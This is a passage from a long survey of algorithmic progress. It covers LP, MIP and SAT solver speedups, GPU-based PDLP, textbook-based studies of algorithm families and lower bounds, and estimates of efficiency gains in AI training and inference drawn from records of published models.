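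The test sets favour the new solvers in some ways. Developers compete on public rankings and have tuned their products on MIPLIB for years, and people tend to submit models that the solvers of the day struggled with. The sets are also biased in the other direction. Analysts write models that they expect their software to handle, so problems that remain out of reach are scarce in any collection.

### New solvers on old computers

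Bixby ends his MIP slides by comparing today's solver on a 1991 computer with a 1991 solver on today's computer. He calculates that the first is about 300 times faster, but this figure has the same problems as the 1.3 million. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) actually ran this kind of comparison for the satisfiability problem (SAT).

Three solvers from 2016–2019 ran on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and three solvers from 1996–2003 ran on a Xeon server from 2019. Each group also ran on the machine from its own period. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 instances. The table gives the number of instances solved.

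| Solver | Year | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of these three | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of these three | | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 instances each, while old solvers on the new computer averaged 80. The two groups tied at 124 when counting every instance that at least one solver in the group solved. By that count, old solvers on the old computer solved 87, so newer software or newer hardware alone added 37 instances, and the two together added 111.

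The contest was close largely because all three old solvers already used conflict-driven clause learning, the most important advance in the field. When such a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which of its choices caused it and adds a rule forbidding that combination, so it doesn't explore the same dead end again. Two other solvers of the period, Satz (1998) and SATO (2000), solved only 9 and 19 instances even on the 2019 computer, so a contest starting from those would have favored software by a wide margin. The choice of instances also mattered. Fichte and colleagues rejected an early collection as too easy for modern solvers, and many recent competition instances were too large to run on the old machine. The largest gains from software may be on the instances they had to leave out.

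MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition for SAT solvers, yet it was the worst of the new solvers on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern chips. The old solvers were in turn poorly matched to new machines, and Grasp solved only three more instances on hardware twenty years newer. Koch and colleagues describe the same problem for MIP solvers from 2001, which are 32-bit programs that can use only about four gigabytes of memory and don't use the newer instructions of modern processors. Comparing old and new solvers on a new machine therefore overstates progress in algorithms, because part of the difference comes from this mismatch.

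### The same algorithm, written better

Leiserson's 53,292-fold speedup of matrix multiplication also came from changing only the code on a fixed machine. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues published a version of the experiment in *Science* in 2020. The gain in that version was about 60,000-fold, according to PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law*, but the plain C program was already 47 times faster than the Python one. A programmer who starts from C, as the developers of commercial solvers generally do, could therefore gain closer to 1,300-fold.

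The gain from the same kind of tuning also varies by machine. In the original lecture, hand-written vector instructions and other final optimizations made the program 1.76 times faster. In later MIT course slides, which use a newer server, hand-written vector code ran 15.9 times faster than the best code the compiler produced. Leiserson and colleagues expect future gains from software and hardware design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

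### Linear programming on graphics processors

As late as 2020, according to Koch and colleagues, no leading LP or MIP solver used graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU has thousands of small cores that do simple arithmetic in parallel, but the simplex method works one step at a time, and barrier methods have to solve a large system of equations at every step. LP software has since started improving again because researchers found a method that suits GPUs.

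The method is called the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, or PDHG. It adjusts the amounts of food and the prices of nutrients at the same time. If the nutrients in a food are worth more than the food costs, the method increases the amount of that food. If the diet provides too little of a nutrient, the method raises that nutrient's price. With c for the costs, q for the requirements and K for the table of nutrients in each food, one step is

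x′ = x − η(c − Kᵀy), then y′ = y + σ(q − K(2x′ − x)),

where x holds the amounts, y holds the prices, η and σ set the step sizes, and any negative result becomes 0. In the original diet problem, with both step sizes at 0.3 and everything starting from zero, the amount of each food goes 0, 0.51, 1.00, 1.09, 1.04, 1.00. The price of each nutrient goes 0.90, 0.88, 0.43, 0.27, 0.29, 0.33. The true answers are 1 and 1/3. Each step needs only multiplications by K and simple sums, which a GPU can do in parallel.

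Plain PDHG is too slow for most real LPs. A version called PDLP rescales the problem, adapts the step sizes and periodically restarts from an average of recent points. In a test on 383 LPs with a limit of 100,000 steps, plain PDHG solved 113 to a relative accuracy of one part in 10,000, and PDLP solved 371 (Lu and Yang, 2025, *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*). This gain is algorithmic progress in the strict sense, because the number of steps doesn't depend on the chip.

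*cuPDLP.jl* (2023) moved PDLP to a GPU and was the first program of its kind to match commercial solvers on standard test sets. Its successor, *cuPDLPx* (2025), is another two to six times faster. But comparisons between these programs and traditional solvers no longer run both on the same hardware. In one of the tests that Lu and Yang summarise, a GPU program was 5.7 times faster than Gurobi's barrier method on medium-sized LPs, without presolve. The GPU had about 100 times the peak arithmetic speed of the processor running Gurobi and about 15 times the memory bandwidth, so the GPU program may well have done more computation than Gurobi.

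The answers differ too. That test required an accuracy of one part in 10,000, and when the requirement rose to one part in 100 million, Gurobi's barrier method performed better. Bixby's LP tests required an exact corner, which a MIP solver needs to re-solve the LP quickly at each node. PDHG doesn't provide one without extra work.

GPUs make the most difference on enormous LPs. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) reports solving a model with 1.2 billion variables in 593 seconds on eight GPUs, 128 times faster than PDLP, which had taken 21 hours on a 32-core processor. *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) found that one GPU performed PDHG steps about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. The machines differ, so the comparison is rough, but eight GPUs could account for the whole 128-fold speedup without any improvement in the algorithm.

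The same benchmark includes published times for PDLP and Gurobi on ordinary processors, which are better evidence about the methods themselves. Neither approach is consistently faster, even among the largest LPs. PDLP was faster on a travelling-salesman model with 61 million variables, taking 3.0 hours to Gurobi's 28.1, but slower on a supply-chain model with 201 million variables, taking 18.9 hours to Gurobi's 2.5.

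On more ordinary models the older methods still do well. *D-PDLP* (2026) compared solvers on a standard benchmark, where COPT's simplex and barrier methods solved 50 LPs, while cuPDLPx on one GPU solved 46 and took about twice as long on average. Solver companies have responded by offering both kinds of method. According to *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026), Gurobi, COPT, Xpress, the open-source solver HiGHS and NVIDIA's cuOpt now include GPU versions of PDLP.

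## Surveys of progress across many problems

Choosing problems first and then looking up their history is a better way to learn how fast algorithms usually improve than starting from a success like LP software. Sherry and Thompson came close to this by taking their problems from textbooks. They used course lists from 20 leading universities to choose 11 subfields, such as cryptography, databases and robotics. For each subfield, they took one prominent textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They then traced the algorithms through about 1,140 research papers.

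They group algorithms into families, each made up of all the algorithms that solve the same problem. Comparison sorting, for example, is a family of 18 algorithms that includes merge sort. They included a family if a textbook author treated the problem as important and at least one research paper addressed it, which left 113 families.

### How the survey measures improvement

A new algorithm counts as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grows more slowly with the size of the input. One of the families solves the maximum subarray problem, which asks for the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −2, the answer is 4, −1, 6, with a sum of 9. The brute-force method of 1977 adds up every possible run and takes O(n³) steps. Two improvements soon reduced this to O(n²) and then O(n log n). In 1982 Kadane found an O(n) method, which goes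 through the list once, keeping a running total and starting again whenever the total drops below zero. In this example the running totals are 3, −2, 4, 3, 9 and 7, so the largest sum is 9.

For each family, Sherry and Thompson divide the number of steps in the first algorithm by the number in the best one, ignoring constant factors. They then convert the ratio to a yearly rate:

yearly rate = (first steps / best steps)^(1/t) − 1,

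where t is the number of years, starting no earlier than 1940. With a million numbers, Kadane's method takes a trillion times fewer steps than brute force. Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, that is 93% a year. With a thousand numbers, the gain is a million-fold, or 39% a year.

The measure of hardware progress is SPECInt, a benchmark that times processors on a standard set of programs. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the survey, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, which works out to about 32% a year up to 2017.

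| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family beats hardware only when the input size reaches about a trillion.

The gain from merge sort depends heavily on the size of the input. It replaces n² steps with n log₂ n, if we ignore the simple sort's multiplier of 0.5, as the survey does. This cuts the work by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items, 50,000 for a million and 33 million for a billion. Spread over 40 years, these gains equal 12%, 31% and 54% a year. Merge sort's gain is therefore far smaller than hardware's for a thousand items, roughly equal for a million and much larger for a billion.

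### Half the families barely improved

Progress was very uneven across algorithm families, which the medians don't show. Just under half the families improved little or not at all, even for inputs of size one billion, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year because researchers replaced exponential-time algorithms with polynomial-time ones.

Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, illustrates such a change with the problem of finding the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the least arithmetic. Suppose A has 6 rows and 5 columns, B is 5 by 8, and C is 8 by 4. Computing AB first takes 432 multiplications, while computing BC first takes 280. The number of possible orders grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so checking them all is impractical for long chains. In 1973 Godbole published a method that takes O(n³) steps for a chain of n matrices.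 It finds the best order for short pieces of the chain and combines them. Hu and Shing reduced this to O(n log n) in 1981.

A chain of 1,000 matrices can be multiplied in more than 10⁵⁹⁰ possible orders. No computer could check them all, so the calculated speedup isn't time that anyone saved. The new method made an infeasible task easy, which is arguably more valuable than a speedup. But this can happen only once per problem, so a rate of 1,000% a year is a poor basis for a forecast.

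Even the moderate rates average over long gaps between improvements. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, often over many decades, while processors got faster almost every year.

The results don't seem to depend much on which families are included. The draft version used 128 families, and its shares for the three input sizes were 17%, 30% and 45%, with 13% of families transformed.

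### What growth rates leave out

If better growth rates usually came with larger constant factors, the survey would overstate progress. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting the steps in the first and last algorithms of each family, mostly from the original papers' pseudocode. They could do this for 65% of the families, and including the constant factors barely changed the gains. The result may not hold for the remaining families, because the algorithms whose steps are hardest to count may also have the largest constants, as in matrix multiplication.

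The omission of typical-case speed is more serious, as linear programming best illustrates. The simplex method takes exponential time in the worst case but is efficient in practice, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. The ellipsoid method of the 1970s was the first to solve linear programs in polynomial time, but it is slow in practice. By the survey's measure, the ellipsoid method was a huge advance, but the 43,500-fold speedup from better simplex code doesn't count as progress.

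The number of simplex steps typically grows only in proportion to the number of constraints, according to *Introduction to Linear and Combinatorial Optimization*, a course from the Berlin research institute ZIB. Spielman and Teng offered an explanation in 2004. They showed that when the numbers in a worst-case input are changed slightly at random, the expected running time is polynomial. The slow cases depend on exact coincidences between numbers, which real data rarely contain.

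The survey also doesn't count replacing one exponential-time algorithm with another as progress, because large inputs remain out of reach either way. It would therefore exclude the timetabling method that replaces 10²⁰ candidate timetables with about 21 million steps, along with nearly all the improvements that made MIP and SAT solvers faster. The survey probably understates the progress that users have seen on hard problems, and it can't show whether the gains in LP solvers were typical.

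*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) addresses another gap, approximate answers. It surveys 118 problems, largely the same ones, and includes only algorithms with a proved limit on the error. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An O(n³) algorithm can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

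Gains of this kind are uncommon. Approximation improved the growth rate for about 20% of the problems. It gave polynomial-time algorithms for between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard ones, and it raised the share of problems solvable in linear time from 35% to 43%. But 85–90% of the problems showed no noticeable speedup at any of the input sizes or error levels tested. Li and colleagues found no approximation algorithms for 60 of the 118 problems, in some cases because the answer is yes or no and can't be approximated.

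They take this as a reason to doubt that deep learning will find good approximations for most problems. The inference is weak because a method can work well on ordinary inputs without a proven guarantee, as the simplex method did for decades.

Two theses from Thompson's group cover parallel computing and memory. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones. Most of the parallel improvements save time by spreading the work over many processors, but don't reduce the total computation. Rome found that few families have improved in memory use, but according to the summary on Algorithm Wiki's *Research* page, those few have typically improved faster than memory chips.

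### Grace's six domains

Textbook surveys also leave out tasks with no exact definition of success, such as playing chess or translating a sentence. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers several of these tasks. Grace used records of actual performance, which reflect constant factors and typical cases, and tried to separate out the effect of hardware.

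| Domain | Main data | Pace of progress | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability (SAT) | Solver competitions, 2007–2011 | 5–15% a year | Small, as the machines changed little |
| Chess | Rating lists | 50 rating points a year | About half, very uncertain |
| Go | Ratings and matches against people | One handicap stone a year | About half |
| Factoring | Largest numbers factored | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
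| Physics simulation | A 2004 report on scientific computing | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed-integer programming | Versions of CPLEX | Speed doubled every year | None, as the computer was fixed |
| Machine learning | Accuracy in speech, language and vision | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

(Chess and Go make up one domain, game playing.)

Grace concludes that algorithmic gains have been roughly 50–100% as large as hardware gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a 1,000-fold speedup from hardware, algorithms gave a further 32-fold to 1,000-fold, or a third to a half of the total gain on that scale. Bixby's average for LPs, at 52%, is just above that range, and the production-planning model, at 61%, is further above it.

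The chess estimate shows how rough the split between hardware and software is. By one rule of thumb, doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points to a program's rating. At 32% a year, speed doubles every two and a half years, so hardware would supply about 24 of the 50 points a year. But Grace calculated that a doubling in speed added only 0–30 points when one rating list switched to new machines in 2008, which would mean that most of the improvement came from software.

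The SAT competitions provide the cleanest evidence. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in two consecutive competitions. On average, the later solvers took 35% less time after two years, or 19% less a year. This is above the 5–15% in the report's summary, and Grace doesn't explain the difference. Times fell by 24% a year on instances that had taken over 100 seconds, but by only 9% on those that had taken under a second.

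Progress looks much faster on instances picked to show it. In a collection by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva, the time to solve one instance fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 180,000-fold gain on unspecified hardware. Even that collection includes an instance that no solver finished in any year it covers.

Grace acknowledges that several of her other domains have this selection problem. The physics data come from a report that argued for more support for large simulations. The MIP figure is based on Bixby's chained CPLEX comparisons, and the same chapter cites Grötschel's production-planning model, so her overall result is not independent of the LP and MIP evidence. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50–100% estimate "with low confidence" and notes that machine learning had sped up since 2013.

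The apparent slowdown in machine learning before then depended partly on the choice of measure. Reported accuracy at parsing, or working out the grammar of sentences, rose from 90% in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008. That is a gain of only 3.2 percentage points, but it means about a third fewer errors, if the tests are comparable.

### Families that have already reached a lower bound

Sherry and Thompson's survey found that researchers improved about a third of the known algorithm families in the 1970s, but 7% in the 2010s. To see how much room for improvement remained, Liu searched the literature for lower bounds on all 113 families. She classed 64% as optimal, meaning the best algorithm's growth rate matches the lower bound, and another 15% as close to optimal.

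The most secure part of the 64% is a group of 50 families with polynomial running times. In 32 of them, the best algorithm takes time proportional to n, as Kadane's method does, and usually no algorithm can be faster because a program has to read its input. Another 12 have a tight bound of n log n, as sorting does, and the remaining 6 have a tight bound of n².

Most of the other "optimal" families are NP-hard problems, which Liu counts as settled if P and NP differ. This is too generous, because P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm but not a much better exponential one. Cutting 2ⁿ steps to 1.1ⁿ would reduce the work for an input of size 100 from about 10³⁰ steps to 14,000, and the running time would still be exponential. "Close" is also a loose label, since it covers any gap smaller than a factor of n. A gap of √n would leave room for a 1,000-fold gain on an input of size one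 million.

Two more lower bounds, for maximum flow and sequence alignment, depended on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Sequence alignment asks how few single-character edits turn one string into another, and biologists use it to compare DNA. The strong hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so the October 2026 disproof of the ordinary one refuted both. Without the strong hypothesis, the best lower bound for sequence alignment in Liu's list drops from n² to n log n. This doesn't provide a faster algorithm, but it removes that reason to think none exists.

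A later estimate from the same group is lower. According to Li and colleagues, the group's work on lower bounds found that known algorithms are optimal for around half the problems. Excluding every exponential-time problem from Liu's count gives a similar share, between 44% and 49% of the 113 families.

Limits of this kind probably explain part of the slowdown since the 1970s, but not all of it. Even if every improvement in the 2010s came from the 36% of families that Liu did not class as optimal, only about a fifth of those families improved during the decade. Researchers may also have used up the easier ideas, or moved on to approximate and parallel algorithms. Textbook problems are unusually well studied, so a smaller share of other problems may be at a proved limit.

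Even when an algorithm matches the lower bound, tuning can still make it faster, as in Leiserson's matrix example. For linear programming, the only lower bound Liu lists is the trivial one, the time it takes to read the input.

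## Efficiency gains estimated from records of AI models

An AI model improves gradually as its developers use more computation to train it, and no formula gives the number of steps needed to reach a certain level of skill. Researchers therefore measure progress in AI training mostly from records of published models. They note when each model came out, how much computation its training took and how well it performs, then estimate how much less computation later models needed to perform equally well.

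Such an estimate is a residual, because it covers every improvement that growth in computation can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to productivity, which economists estimate as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. The residual includes better algorithms, but also better training data and any tuning of models to the tests that measure them.

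### Compute-equivalent gain

In its simplest form, the fitted equation is

performance = k × ln(computation) + b,

where the slope k sets how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Suppose that ten times as much computation adds 10 points to a model's performance, and that a model released a year later scores 5 points higher than its predecessor with the same computation. With the old methods, those 5 points would have taken √10, or about 3.2, times as much computation. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain. In general, when b rises by Δb, the gain is exp(Δb / k).

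The slope appears in an exponent, so a modest error in it greatly changes the estimated efficiency gain. If ten times as much computation added only 5 points, the same 5-point improvement from better methods would count as a tenfold gain.

As computation increases, the percentage of test questions that a model answers correctly follows an S-shaped curve, which researchers convert to a straight line. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains the shape. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and a single wrong token spoils it. A model that gets 90% of tokens right almost never answers correctly. At 99% it answers 37% of questions correctly, at 99.9% it answers 90%, and at 99.99% it answers 99%. Each step cuts the error rate per token tenfold and, according to the usual scaling laws, takes the same multiple of computation as the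 one before, so the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

### Early estimates for images and text

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gave one of the first estimates, without using a fitted equation. Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source image-recognition models and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computation to match AlexNet's accuracy from 2012. The computation needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, halving about every 15 months. The method resembles the reruns of old solvers, but it covers only one level of accuracy.

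Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted an equation to records of models tested on ImageNet, the same collection of pictures. They estimated that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year, with an uncertainty interval of 4 to 25 months for the halving time. Hernandez and Brown's slower rate falls within that interval.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for models that predict text. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured each one's loss, meaning how badly it predicts the next token, on standard collections of text. Their equation is roughly

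loss = A / (pN)ᵅ + B / (qD)ᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The factors p and q grow exponentially with the release date, and represent how much further each parameter and each token goes with newer methods. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the total gain in efficiency is p × q.

The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×, close to the range of 2× to 6× in the *International AI Safety Report*. The true uncertainty is larger. Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI later gave a recalculated interval of 1.5× to 64× a year in its article *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

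Ho and colleagues extrapolated their results to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Halving the required computation every 8.4 months for nine years would give a gain of only about 7,400-fold, so the larger figure must rest on a slightly faster rate. They caution that nothing in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Over the same years, the computation developers used for training grew about a million-fold. If the 22,000-fold estimate is right, algorithms account for 42% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

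The transformer, the 2017 design that most language models have used since, had an estimated compute-equivalent gain of 7.2. That is equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate, but the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

### When developers' choices bias the slope

The 2024 equation assumes that all developers who release a model on the same date have equally good methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that this assumption is false and could bias the result in either direction.

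If the best-funded developers also have the best methods, their models do well both because they are large and because the methods are good. The fitted equation attributes the whole advantage to size, so its slope is too steep and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The error could also go the other way if a developer with superior methods stops at a modest size because its model already leads the field, while a weaker rival spends heavily on a larger model to catch up. The equation then underestimates the benefit of size and overestimates algorithmic progress.

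In a simulation, Whitfill set the true rate of progress to 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between the size of the training data and the unrecorded quality of the methods was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

He also compared the exponent β with results from controlled experiments, which keep the methods fixed and vary only the scale. These give about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. Taken literally, the gap means the fit overstates the growth rate ninefold. If the correction applied to the whole 2.7× a year, only about 12% a year would remain. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Ho nevertheless describes the criticism as potentially devastating.

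A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), avoids much of the problem. It used 1,324 scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then estimated the slope within families of models that one developer had trained at different sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in methods can't distort the slope.

Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta and with four models each. Their average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the gain was exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6× a year. The estimate changes a great deal with the choice of models for the slope:

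| Models used for the slope | Slope k | Gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models together | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The 2.7× is probably too low. Later models tend to have both more computation and better methods, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the gains from better methods to computation. The 20× is also doubtful, because Ho and colleagues could not explain why the LLaMA 3.1 slope was so shallow. The other two families suggest 4× or 5×, so a ninefold overstatement in the earlier paper seems unlikely, though eight models from one company are weak evidence. Every row also depends on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at all scales, which the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025)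 contradict.

### Why estimates range from 3× to 60× a year

Published estimates range from 3× to 60× a year, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The highest comes from Aaron Scher's analysis for MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several levels of capability, Scher found models that reached it with less and less computation and fitted a line through them. One way of combining these lines gives 60× a year, while the median line gives 16×. Scher expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

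Each line is based on only a few models, so chance can affect it a lot. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth as much computation to train. Extrapolating from this pair alone would give a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. Ho and colleagues tried this approach as a check on their main result and got estimates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×.

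Another difference is that Scher measures "catch-up" progress, the fall in the computation needed to match an existing model, rather than progress at the frontier. A developer who is catching up can use the existing model's output as training data, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an older model, BERT, with about 3% of its training computation. That roughly thirtyfold saving leaves out the computation used to train BERT, and distillation wouldn't help anyone build the first model of a new generation. The estimate of 6× a year excludes models known to be distilled, so both figures could be roughly right, Scher's for developers who are catching up and 6× for those at the frontier.

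Ho's best guess for all of training is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower figures that are closer to each other: a halving of the compute needed every eight months (about 2.8× a year) from Epoch AI, a guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 3× a year from a study of prices. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price study is about the cost of running models, not training them.

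### Shared progress and differences between developers

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) dropped the assumption that all developers are equally good. They analysed the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation has separate terms for computation, release period and developer, and they attribute the remaining variation in scores to the individual model.

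Progress that developers shared cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5× a year measured between the midpoints of those periods. On a test of difficult mathematics, the factor was 11.

In the same data, the computation behind the best-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold, so a factor of 7.5 is only 19% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. This comparison probably understates the role of algorithms at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, even though OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March 2023. Growth of 5,000-fold in about two years is also far more than the 4× a year that Genewein and colleagues give for the largest training runs.

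The differences between developers were larger than the shared progress. DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times more efficiently than small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times more efficiently. Part of Microsoft's advantage may come from its small Phi models, which relied heavily on synthetic data (text generated by other models). Even after adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much computation as one at the 90th.

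This variation helps explain the highest estimates of progress. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model that could score 15%, after correcting for guesses. The computation it needed fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. The shared gain in the same data was 7.5-fold. A line through record-setting models includes only the most efficient developers' most efficient models, so it mixes progress over time with differences that exist at any one time.

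Such gaps persist. In September 2026, the AI company Magic announced a training recipe that it said matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the computation (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). If other developers adopted the recipe, a record of published models would show a sudden burst of progress, even though the method would not be new.

### Better data or better algorithms

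A model can need fewer training tokens because its algorithm learns more from each one or because the tokens are better. Either would raise the factor q in the 2024 equation, so the equation combines the two effects. The difference matters for forecasts because developers might run out of ways to improve data before they run out of ideas for algorithms, or the other way round.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a September 2026 experiment in which Patel and Han varied training recipes and data separately. They studied pretraining, the main stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text. They then trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tasks.

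Replacing the 2019 training text with the 2025 text cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text drew on far more of the web, and its makers trained a program to recognise the pages most likely to improve a model.

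If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold over the six years. When Patel and Han changed both together, the gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over the same period, so the savings in computation must overlap considerably. They still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at one level of computation.

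There are several reasons not to apply the 12-fold figure to the largest models:

- The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a millionth of the 10²⁵ typical of frontier models in 2024. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text. Larger ones need so much text that strict filtering can leave them short.
- Many improvements in recipes keep training stable or make it practical at a large scale. A small experiment gives them little credit.
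- The tasks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A collection called the Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 web pages, perhaps because those tasks didn't reward what it added.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the 2025 experiments on scale, disputes the view that most progress comes from data. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. All entrants train on the same text, yet efficiency has improved by about 1.6× a year since the original GPT-2 in 2019.

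People who retrained GPT-2 on newer text matched its score on one test with three to ten times fewer tokens. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, and a model learns less from repeated text than from fresh text. Much of the saving therefore came from using data more sensibly. One estimate of the gain from better text alone is 2× to 4×. *AutoData* (2026) reports that in a related competition, switching from one modern text collection to another cut training time by 27%, a gain of about 1.4×.

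Data quality matters at small scales, but nobody has measured how much it contributes to efficiency gains at the frontier. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed stock of text. Further gains from data quality would have to come from new sources, such as synthetic text or material that experts write for training.

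### Models that reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. The estimate of 2.7× a year leaves out this training, which happens after pretraining. Epoch AI puts the gain from the early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on tests of mathematics and science. It can't give a yearly trend because developers publish too little about the computation they use for this stage.

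The tenfold figure covers only the computation used for training. A reasoning model writes many more tokens per answer, so each use takes more computation, which offsets part of the saving. The gain is also likely to be smaller on tasks where working step by step doesn't help.

Reasoning models may account for some of the difference between 2.7× and 6× a year, since the newer estimate includes them. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But this acceleration began several months before the first reasoning models appeared, and the method used to detect it also found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

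### Falling prices for running models

The price of using a model is evidence about the efficiency of inference, the computation a trained model needs to produce its answers. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of the price of reaching a fixed test score. The price fell by 5× to 10× a year in one study and by an average of 13× in the other.

Only part of the 5× to 10× yearly fall in price comes from better algorithms. Hardware has also become cheaper, companies have learned to serve many users more efficiently on the same chips, and competition has reduced profit margins. To isolate the algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked only at open models, which sell at close to cost because any company can host them, and then divided by the fall in hardware prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the remaining gain as 3.22× a year, with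 a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. On a logarithmic scale, that is between half and three-quarters of the total fall. The estimate comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half.

Tadepalli pools this figure with three estimates from training and arrives at 2.5× a year, with a range of about 1.5× to 7.5×. Pooling assumes that the two kinds of efficiency improve at similar rates, which need not be true. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the amount that would minimise training computation, because the smaller model is cheaper to run. Dwarkesh Podcast reports that frontier models use up to 100 times that amount. This lowers the price of each answer but raises the computation needed for training, so prices can fall quickly even when training has become no more efficient.

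## Experiments that take AI training methods apart

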